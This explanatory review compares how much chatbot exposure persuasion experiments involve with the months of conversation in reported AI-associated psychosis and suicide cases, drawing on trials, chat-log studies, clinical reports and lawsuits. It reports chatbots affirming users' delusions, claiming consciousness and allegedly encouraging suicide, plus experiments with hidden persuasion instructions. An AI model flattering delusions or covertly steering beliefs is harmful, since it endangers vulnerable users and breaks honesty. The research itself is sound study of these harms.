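# Exposure dose in AI persuasion: single-session experiments and months-long chatbot conversations

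## Two kinds of evidence and what "dose" means

AI persuasion research studies whether, and how much, talking with a chatbot changes what a person believes or does. A chatbot here is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that holds conversations in ordinary language and runs on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text. The evidence comes from two largely separate sources. Social scientists pay volunteers to have a short conversation, usually about politics, and measure their opinions before and after it. Psychiatrists, lawyers, journalists and computer scientists reconstruct what happened to people who talked with a chatbot for weeks or months and became delusional, suicidal or violent. The experiments are good at isolating cause and effect, but a typical one covers about ten minutes, while the case material covers months without any experimental controls.

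### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of the experiments are single-session, meaning each participant has one conversation with a chatbot and the researchers measure attitudes before and after it. A session is one sitting and can include many turns. A turn is one message from the user and the chatbot's reply.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person passed a short writing test, read a consent form explaining that the study might involve a conversation with an AI model, and gave demographic details. The software then picked a political issue at random. Participants rated their agreement with statements about it from 0 to 100 and wrote down why they held that view.

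Participants then talked with the model, which the researchers had instructed to persuade them of a preset stance using one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or presenting a lot of facts. Participants had to complete two turns and could continue to ten. Immediately afterwards, they rated the same statements again, explained any change, answered questions about the conversation and read a debriefing. A control group gave the same ratings without having a persuasive conversation.

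The control group's task varies from study to study. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. Researchers call this an active control because both groups chat with an AI, but only one encounters an argument. The choice of comparison determines what the experiment measures. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants gave the same ratings before and after a conversation of at least three exchanges, but they were randomly assigned to read a warning first or not. Its main comparison is therefore between warned and unwarned people who all talked to a persuasive chatbot.

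A control group is necessary because second ratings can differ from first ratings for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Someone who has just written out the reasons for an opinion may find them weaker than expected, and many people will pick a slightly different number when they see the same scale twice. Both things happen in the control group too, so comparing the groups removes their effect. But people can guess what the researchers hope to see after a chatbot has tried to persuade them about rent control, and probably can't after chatting about a neutral topic, so the comparison doesn't remove the effect of that guess.

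### Percentage points and standard deviations

Suppose 200 people rate their agreement with the statement "The government should build more nuclear power stations", and 100 are randomly assigned to a persuasive chat and 100 to a neutral one. Both groups average 50 before the chat. Afterwards, the persuasive group averages 62 and the neutral group 52. The persuasive group moved by 12 points, but the neutral group moved by 2 without any persuasion, so the persuasive effect is 62 − 52 = 10 percentage points. Because random assignment makes the starting averages roughly equal, researchers can compare the second ratings directly. They use the first ratings mainly to make the estimate more precise.

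A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers scatter around their average. If it is 25 points in the nuclear example, the effect is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 standard deviations. On an issue that divides people more sharply, with a standard deviation of 40, the same 10 points would be 0.25 standard deviations. The result of this division is called a standardised effect, and one common version is Cohen's d. Standardised effects let researchers compare studies that use different scales, but they often have to be calculated from other statistics. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools experiments none of which reported a standardised effect, so all the effects in it were calculated from means, standard deviations or test statistics.

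"Percentage point" is the more ambiguous of the two units. It means one point on the 0 to 100 agreement scale in the Hackenburg experiments, but one voter in a hundred in an election poll. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the effect of one openly persuasive conversation as 0.36 standard deviations, as 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and as 21 percentage points when one of the questions is recoded as a yes-or-no vote. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 0.49 becomes about 12, so the same conversation could correctly be described as having a 12-point or a 21-point effect.

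### Where knowledge of crisis cases comes from

A crisis case is a documented or alleged episode of delusion, self-harm, suicide or violence linked to heavy chatbot use. Newspapers often call this "AI psychosis". *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, uses "AI-associated psychosis" as a description, not an established diagnosis. It cautions that the reports so far can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that a chatbot caused or worsened anyone's illness.

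The most detailed material is the conversations. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed the logs of 19 people. Some had answered an open survey for users who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit support community, and a few were referred by journalists who had investigated the events behind the logs. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, which makes sense for a study of what delusional conversations look like but leaves no comparison with people who talked just as much and came to no harm.

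Clinicians have published individual cases. In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages, in which the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. Clinical reports like this are useful because someone examined the patient and asked about other explanations. Aquilina names several, including a family history of mood disorder and a probable viral illness. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) print excerpts from their patient's chats and note that the public had until then learned of the phenomenon mainly through the news media.

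Much of the rest comes from the press and the courts, which draw on each other. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, for instance, covers a mother's lawsuit alleging that the design of ChatGPT led to her daughter's death. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, announced three more suits against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. A complaint may quote private messages that no researcher has seen, but the plaintiff's lawyers choose the quotations. The number of complaints also does not show how many independent accounts there are. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the suits that eight state attorneys general filed against the company that same week.

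### What counts as a dose

Dose is the amount of exposure to a chatbot's influence. The word comes from medicine, where a doctor can state a dose in milligrams. Dose is harder to specify outside medicine. In *Variation in the operationalisation of dose in implementation of health promotion interventions*, Rowbotham, Conte and Hawe (2019) reviewed 130 articles on health programmes and found that researchers used the word to mean the amount of a programme that staff delivered, the amount that participants took in, attendance, and occasionally how well the staff did their job.

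Speech therapy offers a tidy illustration of why the unit matters. Tarvainen, Ståhlberg-Forsén and colleagues (2026), in *Defining the Level of Need and Total Intervention Time*, take a 45-minute session in which the therapist gives a child 90 recasts, meaning that the therapist repeats what the child said in a corrected form. With one session a week for ten weeks, the child hears

90 recasts × 1 session per week × 10 weeks = 900 recasts.

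The same course of therapy lasts 450 minutes. A slower therapist who gave 30 recasts a session would also take 450 minutes, but the child would hear 300 recasts in total.

For chatbots, dose could be measured in minutes, turns, words, claims, sessions or days, and these units are just as hard to convert into one another. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's replies averaged 294 words, while those of champion debaters typing their replies for the same task averaged 54. Six turns would count as the same dose for both, even though the AI would produce roughly 1,760 words of argument and a debater about 320.

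The dose a researcher plans can also differ from the dose a participant gets. For eight weeks, Velez and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The subject never came up for 40 percent of those participants, so their dose was eight weeks measured in calendar time but zero measured in arguments. Users may also not read an argument that appears on the screen, which is why the health researchers in the review by Rowbotham and colleagues often recorded "dose delivered" and "dose received" separately.

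### Intensity, repetition and calendar time

"A lot of exposure" to a chatbot can mean strong messages, many conversations, or conversations that continue over a long period. An afternoon with a chatbot that declares its love is intense but brief. Twenty mild conversations could fill one weekend or be spread over twenty weeks, and there is no reason to assume the effect would be the same, since people can forget, sleep, or talk to somebody else between conversations.

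Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, separated these senses of "dose" more fully than most studies. They controlled intensity with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to turn a trait up or down. The trait was relationship-seeking, which covered warmth, humour, simulated emotion and confiding in the user. A multiplier, λ, set the strength, and the team built five versions of one model, from λ = −1 (cold and formal) to λ = +1 (the most relationship-seeking). They randomly assigned each participant to one version.

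Kirk and colleagues varied repetition by running two trials. In one, participants had a conversation every weekday for four weeks; in the other, they had a single conversation and completed a final survey a month later. Both trials lasted about a month, so a difference between their results suggests an effect of repeated conversations rather than of time passing. This comparison is a little weaker than the one between values of λ because the two trials used separate groups of volunteers, though both were drawn from the same pool. The trials also don't show whether twenty conversations in a month have a different effect from twenty in a weekend. Kirk and colleagues use "dose" only for intensity and call repetition "exposure". Most health researchers count repetition as part of the dose, so anyone comparing the two literatures has to account for the different definitions.

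### Assigned dose and chosen dose

When people are randomly assigned to different doses, the groups are similar on average, so a later difference between them is probably due to the dose. This reasoning fails when people choose their own dose. In one study that Rowbotham and colleagues reviewed, participants in telephone weight-loss programmes who had more counselling calls lost more weight. The calls may have helped, but people who were already losing weight may also have been more willing to answer the phone.

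In every crisis case, the user chose the dose rather than being assigned it. The users in the logs that Moore and colleagues collected sent thousands of messages, and whatever led them to do so (loneliness, excitement, the early stages of an illness) may itself have affected what they came to believe.

Even in randomised experiments, participants can partly choose their own dose. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned whether participants met a persuasive chatbot, but let them leave after two turns or stay for as many as ten. If those who stayed longer also changed their minds more, the extra turns might have persuaded them, or open-minded people might have stayed longer. Velez and colleagues had a similar problem, since their participants picked their own topics and people who liked discussing the economy heard more about basic income. Their main analysis avoids this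 by comparing everyone whose chatbot had the hidden instruction with everyone whose chatbot did not, whether or not the subject came up.

### What short experiments might get wrong

Single-session experiments may understate how much a chatbot can influence someone, because participants use an unfamiliar system only once and for a short time. Velez and colleagues point out that at home, people use a chatbot they know, which often draws on earlier conversations and could return to a subject over weeks.

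The same researchers also explain why experiments might instead overstate real-world persuasion. An experiment guarantees that a persuasive conversation takes place. Outside experiments, few users ever raise any particular political topic, and a chatbot that keeps bringing one up risks being noticed and used less. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's own account of the 2025 Hackenburg experiments, concedes that people might not hold such long, fact-heavy discussions outside a study. This objection is strong for political campaigning but much weaker for crisis cases, where the users kept the conversation going themselves.

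Alternatively, moving a few points on a question about housing policy might be a different process from coming to believe that one has supernatural powers. If so, multiplying the effect of a ten-minute conversation would not explain how someone comes to hold such a belief. In most experiments, the chatbot argues against the participant's view or for a stance chosen without regard to it, whereas the chatbots in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied mostly affirmed what the user already thought. Researchers cannot settle the question directly because ethics rules bar them from reproducing a crisis in volunteers.

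## How much exposure trials and crisis cases involved

A conversation in a typical persuasion experiment has about 14 messages. The 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues analysed exchanged an average of about 20,600 messages each, roughly 1,470 times as many. The ratio is lower for the 13 people who fell below that average, and much lower in comparison with longer trials.

### Exposure in the trials

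The figure of 14 comes from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the average conversation lasted 9 minutes and 7 turns, or 14 messages counting both sides. Participants could leave after two turns for the same fee, so on average they talked for much longer than they had to. Each conversation exposed them to about 5.6 checkable factual statements on average. Some participants had more than one conversation and so received a larger total dose. Some single-session experiments are shorter. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), in which American Democrats and Republicans discussed a political issue with a chatbot playing a partisan, allowed no more than four.

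Multi-session trials, in which the same people talk with a chatbot repeatedly over days or weeks, involve more exposure. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults hold one conversation a week for four weeks. The dose was unusually well controlled. Every conversation lasted exactly ten turns, so each person exchanged 80 messages with the chatbot. Participants kept the same topic throughout (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation), and the chatbot had a hidden instruction to keep its replies to about 100 words and never let the user change the subject. Over 40 turns, each participant received around 4,000 words from the chatbot, nearly all of them on the topic.

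Other trials set the dose in minutes. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to discuss personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days, or 75 to 100 minutes in total. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, the weekday conversations lasted 5 to 10 minutes each, or 100 to 200 minutes over all 20. Participants could miss one conversation a week, but few did. In total, 1,996 people rated 37,556 conversations, about 19 each. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants were instructed to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes on each of 28 days, so anyone who complied spent at least 140 minutes. Sessions were further apart in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), where people had three sessions over four weeks to discuss whether news items were true, with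 about nine turns per conversation.

The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues was the longest of these trials, but it exposed participants to very little persuasion. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, or about 80 in total. Universal basic income came up in an average of 3.0 conversations for participants whose chatbot was supposed to argue for it, and 1.8 for those whose chatbot was supposed to argue against it. Participants probably encountered fewer arguments in eight weeks than participants in the Hackenburg experiments did in 9 minutes.

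Longer trials also lose participants, some many more than others. Of the 2,644 people who registered for the study by Carrillo and colleagues, 814 completed all four conversations, and the researchers kept 770 after checking answer quality. The 80-message dose therefore applies to only 29 percent of those who registered, and they may have liked the chatbot more than those who left. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91 percent of those who had a first conversation were still taking part four weeks later.

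The table below compares the trials with the 19 chat logs and the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian whose exchange with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, according to Fortune (2025). For the multi-session trials, it gives the planned conversation time or number of messages.

| Study or case | Conversations per person | Period | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 or more | One sitting | 9 minutes and 14 messages per conversation (averages) |
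| Carrillo and colleagues | 4 | 4 weekly sessions | 80 messages |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 | 5 days | 75 to 100 minutes |
| Kirk and colleagues, repeated conversations | 20 | 4 weeks | 100 to 200 minutes |
| *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* | 28 | 28 days | At least 140 minutes |
| Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion | About 80 (paid minimum) | 8 weeks | 1.8 or 3.0 conversations mentioning basic income (averages) |
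| Moore and colleagues, mean of 19 users | 251 | 346 to 1,006 days (11 dated logs) | 20,600 messages |
| Moore and colleagues, median of 19 users | 120 | As above | 12,062 messages |
| Allan Brooks | One long exchange | 21 days | 300 hours, over 1 million words |

### The arithmetic of the 19 chat logs

Moore and colleagues had 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, counting messages from both the users and the chatbots. The averages are:

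391,562 messages ÷ 19 users ≈ 20,600 messages per user

4,761 conversations ÷ 19 users ≈ 250 conversations per user

391,562 messages ÷ 4,761 conversations ≈ 82 messages per conversation

The median conversation in these logs, however, had only 14 messages, the same as the average conversation in the Hackenburg experiments. The users had about 250 conversations each, compared with the single experimental conversation used for comparison, and theirs were about 6 times as long on average (82 ÷ 14 messages). The ratio of 1,470 is the product of these two factors.

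Most of these people's messages were in long conversations. About 2,380 conversations had 14 messages or fewer. Even if each had the full 14, together they would contain about 33,000 messages, less than 9 percent of the total. The longer half of the conversations contained the other 91 percent or more, averaging at least 150 messages each, and the longest had 5,067. Fourteen users supplied more than one conversation, and each of them had at least one with more than 550 messages. A single-session experiment is thus a reasonable match for about half of the conversations in the logs, which contain less than a tenth of the messages.

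A conversation in an experiment is one sitting, but in the logs it is a thread that the user can close and return to days later. Participants in the Hackenburg experiments took 9 minutes over 7 turns. At that pace, the thread of 5,067 messages would have taken about 54 hours, so it must have stretched over many sittings.

The same pace allows a rough comparison between the logs and trials that measure exposure in minutes. The mean user's 20,600 messages would have taken about 220 hours, and the median user's 12,062 about 130 hours. Kirk and colleagues asked participants for at most 200 minutes, or a little over 3 hours. On this estimate, the median user spent about 40 times as long in conversation as the most heavily exposed trial participants, and the mean user about 65 times as long. These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since people type at different speeds and some of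 the 19 pasted in long texts. Even so, the longest trials appear to have come much closer to the exposure in crisis cases than a comparison with 14 messages implies.

The averages hide large differences between the 19 users. Two of them, with 121,415 and 67,759 messages, account for 48 percent of the total. Five others supplied a single conversation each, the shortest with 125 messages, not very far above the 80 in the Italian trial. That conversation may well be an excerpt, since all five came as PDF or Word documents rather than ChatGPT's own export files, and Moore and colleagues warn that logs often do not cover a user's whole history. It is therefore weak evidence that a small dose can be enough.

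People with similar totals could also have very different habits. One user exchanged 32,353 messages in 83 conversations, with a median length of 196 messages. Another exchanged 25,657 in 527 conversations, with a median length of 6, though one conversation ran to 1,542. Daily averages varied even more. The heaviest user averaged 208 messages a day for 583 days, equivalent to about 15 experimental conversations a day. Another averaged 6 a day over 882 days, though that average could easily include a few weeks of very heavy use.

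### How the researchers found the 19 users

Moore and colleagues ran their survey from September 2025 to January 2026 and advertised it through public announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth. The advertisement asked for volunteers for a study of how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. Every question was optional, and the researchers had demographic information for only four participants. These were three men and one woman, all between 30 and 55. The logs from the Human Line Project, the support community, included no demographic information. The researchers excluded logs in languages other than English and files they could not easily process, such as images.

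This is a sensible way to find material that people rarely share, but it can't show how much exposure is typical of crisis cases, let alone of heavy users in general. Participants (or their relatives) had to have concluded that the chatbot did harm, still have the messages, and be willing to let strangers read them. Someone who remains convinced of a delusion is unlikely to answer an advertisement about harm from chatbots. The researchers also recruited partly through personal networks, and they thank Brooks, among others, for connecting them with participants. Some participants had already appeared in prominent news stories, so a case in the newspapers and a log in the sample may belong to the same person, and adding the two together could count them twice.

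The average message count could be too high or too low. Journalists probably prefer dramatic cases, which would raise the average, while incomplete logs lower it. When a ChatGPT user edits a message or asks for a new answer, the conversation splits into branches. The researchers kept only one branch of each conversation, which lowers the average further because users would have seen replies that were not counted.

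GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024 and used in ChatGPT, accounts for 81 percent of the messages whose model the researchers could identify. People might spend more or less time with a model that behaves differently. For these reasons, the figure of 20,600 messages describes these 19 people and shouldn't be treated as a threshold at which a user becomes delusional.

### Individual cases

Allan Brooks's exposure is one of the best documented of any single user. In May 2025, Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living near Toronto, came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. He talked with ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Futurism attributes the same number of hours to the New York Times, which reported on a 3,000-page document of the conversations.

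Three hundred hours in 21 days is just over 14 hours a day. The total is 90 times the longest total conversation time in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, in a slightly shorter period. The hour count is probably less reliable than the word count, which can be checked against the transcript. A million words in 300 hours is about 56 words a minute, several times slower than most people read. Some of that time must have gone on typing and thinking, and some may have passed with the chat open but unattended.

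The transcript establishes the content and length of the exchange. Other parts of the story have weaker support. For instance, press accounts describe Brooks as having no history of mental illness, but WAER (2026), an American public radio station, attributes this to Brooks himself. He may well be right, though a transcript cannot confirm it.

Exposure is harder to estimate from lawsuits. On 11 June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US court. According to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), the suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter to kill herself. CBS News reports that the daughter confided in ChatGPT on the night she died, but this does not establish how much she had used it before then.

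Cole (2026), in *Tell Everyone*, reports on Austin Gordon, who died by suicide at 40 after talking with ChatGPT. His death is likewise a fact, but his emotional reliance on the chatbot is an allegation. Even if it is true, reliance does not measure exposure. Someone could depend heavily on a chatbot they open twice a week, or use one all day at work without caring about it. Such descriptions are not enough to include either lawsuit in the table, however serious the allegations are.

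### What message counts cannot show

Message totals include messages unrelated to the harmful belief, and the share that counts as relevant depends on the definition. Moore and colleagues found delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of user messages. If users wrote about half of all messages, that is around 30,000 delusional messages, or 1,600 per person. A broader measure, which also includes, for example, a chatbot claiming to be conscious, covers more than 45 percent of all messages when each user is weighted equally.

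Both percentages are also approximate because a language model assigned the labels. In a hand-checked sample, people agreed with only about two thirds of the labels the model had applied, across all 28 categories combined. The trials differed in how much of the conversation was about the topic being tested. Almost every message in the Italian study concerned the assigned topic, but very few of the 92,308 sessions that Velez and colleagues recorded in their hidden-persuasion group touched on basic income.

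The start of the exposure is also uncertain. Brooks had used ChatGPT for recipes and financial advice before the episode, according to Futurism. Those exchanges may have taught him to trust its answers, though they would not normally be counted as part of the dose. The dated logs in the Moore sample span just under a year to almost three years, and a user may have been delusional for only a small part of that time.

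A message count also doesn't show what time of day the messages were sent. A user could send two hundred messages over lunch breaks and evenings, or send them all between midnight and five in the morning and lose a night's sleep. For Brooks, 14 hours of conversation a day would leave about 10 for sleeping, eating and everything else. Researchers could check the timing in the logs that came as ChatGPT export files, which record when each message was sent.

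The trials also leave out the other people and sources in a user's life. Brooks had been through a divorce. WAER reports that his certainty began to weaken when nobody responded to him. It collapsed after he took ChatGPT's claims to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which eventually told him they were impossible. Another ChatGPT user, James, still believed he had to rescue his chatbot when he came across the New York Times article about Brooks. He recognised his own situation within a few paragraphs.

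## Whether a longer single conversation persuades more

Within a single conversation, a chatbot can deliver a larger dose by taking more turns, writing longer replies or making more claims in each reply. These tend to rise together in ordinary conversations, so an experiment has to vary them separately. The simplest test compares a conversation with a single written message.

### One message or a conversation

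In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments with 76,977 participants and 19 models. For two of the models, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 percentage points further than reading its message, which made the conversation 41 percent more persuasive. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the gap was 3.60 points, or 52 percent.

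If a conversation is 41 percent more persuasive than a single message, the message has 1 ÷ 1.41, or about 71 percent, of the conversation's effect. For GPT-4.5 the share is about 66 percent. So an average conversation of seven turns had roughly one and a half times the effect of one message. A standalone message isn't quite the same as a first turn, since a model with only one chance to persuade will presumably use its best arguments. But the effect clearly doesn't grow in proportion to the number of turns.

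Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain from conversation at all. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another with 1,819 on the place of teachers' political views in schools. GPT-4 argued against each participant's own position in one of four randomly chosen ways:

- a generic message
- a message tailored to the participant's traits and beliefs
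- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which the chatbot asks questions to help people find their own reasons to change

Attitudes moved by about 2.5 to 4 points relative to the control groups, except after the motivational interview on immigration, which had no significant effect. The direct conversation shifted attitudes about as much as the generic message.

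Hackenburg and colleagues say their result contrasts sharply with smaller studies like that of Argyle and colleagues. The two results conflict less if conversation increases persuasion by a similar percentage in both studies. An increase of 41 to 52 percent would add 1.0 to 2.1 points to an effect of 2.5 to 4 points. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they may have missed such a gain.

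The amount of information may also explain part of the difference, since six turns may add little when they mostly repeat the same points. Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the core argument of each conversation or message in one sentence, and the summaries were much the same whichever method GPT-4 used. The motivational interviewer offered no new information and was often the least persuasive of the four.

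Other comparisons are also mixed. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that both static messages and conversations shifted opinions, and questions the assumption that interaction persuades better. Participants became significantly more confident in every condition except the one with a static AI message, so conversation might make people surer of an opinion without moving it further than a static message does. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found conversation substantially more persuasive than a hint, but the hint only named an answer, while the conversation also included arguments.

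*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports a fairer test of the single message. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. The researchers then randomly assigned 364 people to receive one AI message tailored to those reasons, 336 to have a full dialogue, and 203 to chat about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. Replacing the dialogue with the single message did not substantially weaken the reduction in belief. Participants had already written out their reasons, so the model could respond to them directly in its first message.

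### The amount of information

Hackenburg and colleagues did not break down the persuasive effect by number of turns in the main text of their 2025 paper. They did compare the average number of checkable factual claims with the average attitude afterwards for each of eight randomly assigned strategies. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. The strategy that emphasised facts and evidence had an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

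Because the strategies were assigned at random, talkative or open-minded participants drawing more claims out of the model can't explain this pattern. But the strategies also differed in other ways. A model telling stories makes fewer claims than one listing evidence, but it also sounds different. The correlation is also imprecise because there were only eight strategies. The estimate was 0.76, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

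The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of information. British participants discussed a policy by text for two to ten turns with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The humans included 132 ordinary Prolific workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points, and it beat the ordinary workers by 8.2, the top tournament performers by 5.6 and the canvassers by 5.9. In a separate experiment, participants could donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

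Forty-three debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching narrowed the AI's lead to 4.1 points. The researchers also tested a constrained version of the AI, which had to write replies about as long as a debater's and wait about as long before sending them. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

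| Persuader | Turns | Words per reply | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 6.5 | 294 | About 1,900 | About 37 | – |
| Constrained AI | 6.4 | 55 | About 350 | About 12 | −4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 4.7 | 59 | About 280 | About 4.6 | −4.1 points |

Words per conversation is the number of turns multiplied by the words per reply. The figure of 4.6 claims for the debaters is calculated from the finding that coaching added about 1.6 claims, an increase of 54 percent.

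The two versions of the AI took almost the same number of turns, so the number of turns can't explain why one persuaded more than the other. The constrained version made a third as many claims, and its effect was 4.2 points smaller than the other version's effect of about 14 points. Participants' ratings are consistent with the number of claims explaining the difference. Ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much participants had learned were each about 12 points lower for the constrained version on a 100-point scale, roughly twice the drop in enjoyment or in feeling understood. In a statistical model that included both the number of claims and the number of words, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion.

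There are two reasons for caution. First, the constraint changed speed as well as length. At 92 seconds a reply, participants spent almost ten minutes of the conversation waiting, and some may have lost interest. Second, the number of turns hardly differed, so the comparison doesn't show what more turns would do if the amount of information stayed the same.

The debaters' results are also hard to explain by the number of claims alone. They were as persuasive as the constrained AI with fewer than half as many claims and fewer turns. They may have chosen their claims better, or people may persuade partly in ways that a count of facts doesn't capture.

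Each extra claim also seems to add less than the one before. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasion against claims on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling is an equal step, and a straight line accounted for 89 percent of the variation between 13 groups of persuaders. The two versions of the AI allow a rough estimate of what a doubling is worth:

log₂(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.6 doublings

4.2 points ÷ 1.6 doublings ≈ 2.6 points per doubling

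On this estimate, going from 12 claims to 24 adds 2.6 points, and adding another 2.6 takes 24 more claims. The average gain between 12 and 37 claims is about 0.17 points per claim. The 2025 figure of 0.30 came from conversations averaging about 5.6 claims, so the two slopes fit a curve that flattens, although the models and issues differed.

It is still unclear why claims matter. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim might contribute a little, that more claims might raise the chance of including one the person finds convincing, or that a long list might simply look like a strong case. If the second explanation is right, additional claims should stop adding much fairly quickly, since ten more would make little difference to someone who has already heard the convincing one.

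Costello and colleagues also told the model to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive. This roughly halved the length of its replies, and belief in the conspiracy theories still fell substantially. Telling the model to persuade without facts or reasoning was the only change that greatly weakened the effect. The result for shorter replies is compatible with the result for the constrained AI. By the estimate above, halving the number of claims would reduce the 14-point effect by about 2.6 points, less than a fifth, and the researchers had planned their sample to detect a loss of half the effect.

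### Belief change from turn to turn

Researchers can also track persuasion turn by turn within a conversation. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had a chatbot encourage 480 people in Japan to eat more regular or balanced meals. Afterwards, participants reread the conversation and rated how far they had accepted the persuasion at the time of each message they sent. Among the 120 who talked only with the persuading chatbot, acceptance rose after the first turn but did not differ significantly between turns three and four or between turns four and five.

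This is modest evidence of levelling off. A study of 120 people using a five-point scale could miss a small rise, and people rating their own messages in hindsight may remember a smoother change of mind than they experienced. Results from the other groups also show that the shape of the curve depends on what happens in the conversation. Some participants were joined by a second chatbot that played a fellow sceptic and gave in at turn three, and their own acceptance jumped at that turn.

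In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of hindsight by asking people for their current belief after every message from the AI. Most of the conversations had four turns. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort 84 of these belief records into two groups. The 44 people in one group barely changed their beliefs, while the other 40 changed theirs a lot early on, then went partly back before settling. For those 40, the last turns of a short conversation added no persuasion on average and may have undone some of what came earlier.

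The sample is small, and Moore and colleagues call their findings provisional. They also warn that asking people the same question repeatedly can change their answers, for instance by encouraging them to stick to a number they have just given. An average curve would describe neither group well, because it would show moderate persuasion that levels off, when about half the participants hardly changed their minds at any point.

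### Persuasion over successive questions

A chatbot may also lose influence as people get to know it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for. Overall, quiz takers followed Claude 67.5 percent of the time and the humans 59.9 percent.

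Claude's advantage was largest at the start. It led by about 13 points on the first question, but agreement with it fell by about 1.0 point with each further question, while agreement with the human persuaders stayed level. By the tenth question, the fitted lead was

13 − (9 × 1.0) = 4 points.

In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, started about 7 points ahead but lost 0.8 points per question, which left it with almost no lead by the end.

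The decline came mainly from questions on which the AI argued for a wrong answer. On those questions, agreement with Claude fell by 1.58 points per question, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.45 when it argued for the right answer. After quiz takers stayed at least 80 percent confident in a correct answer that Claude disputed, they agreed with Claude less (60.5 percent, against 72.6). There was no such drop when the persuader was human. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount the AI. They also found that both models repeated rhetorical patterns much more than humans did, which may have made the persuasion easier to notice.

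In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed five difficult reasoning questions, one after another, with the same AI adviser, for up to five minutes each. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser persuaded people 67 percent of the time if it had always been right and 21 percent if it had always been wrong. When they didn't reveal the answers, those figures were 38 and 48 percent. People's reliance on the adviser started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

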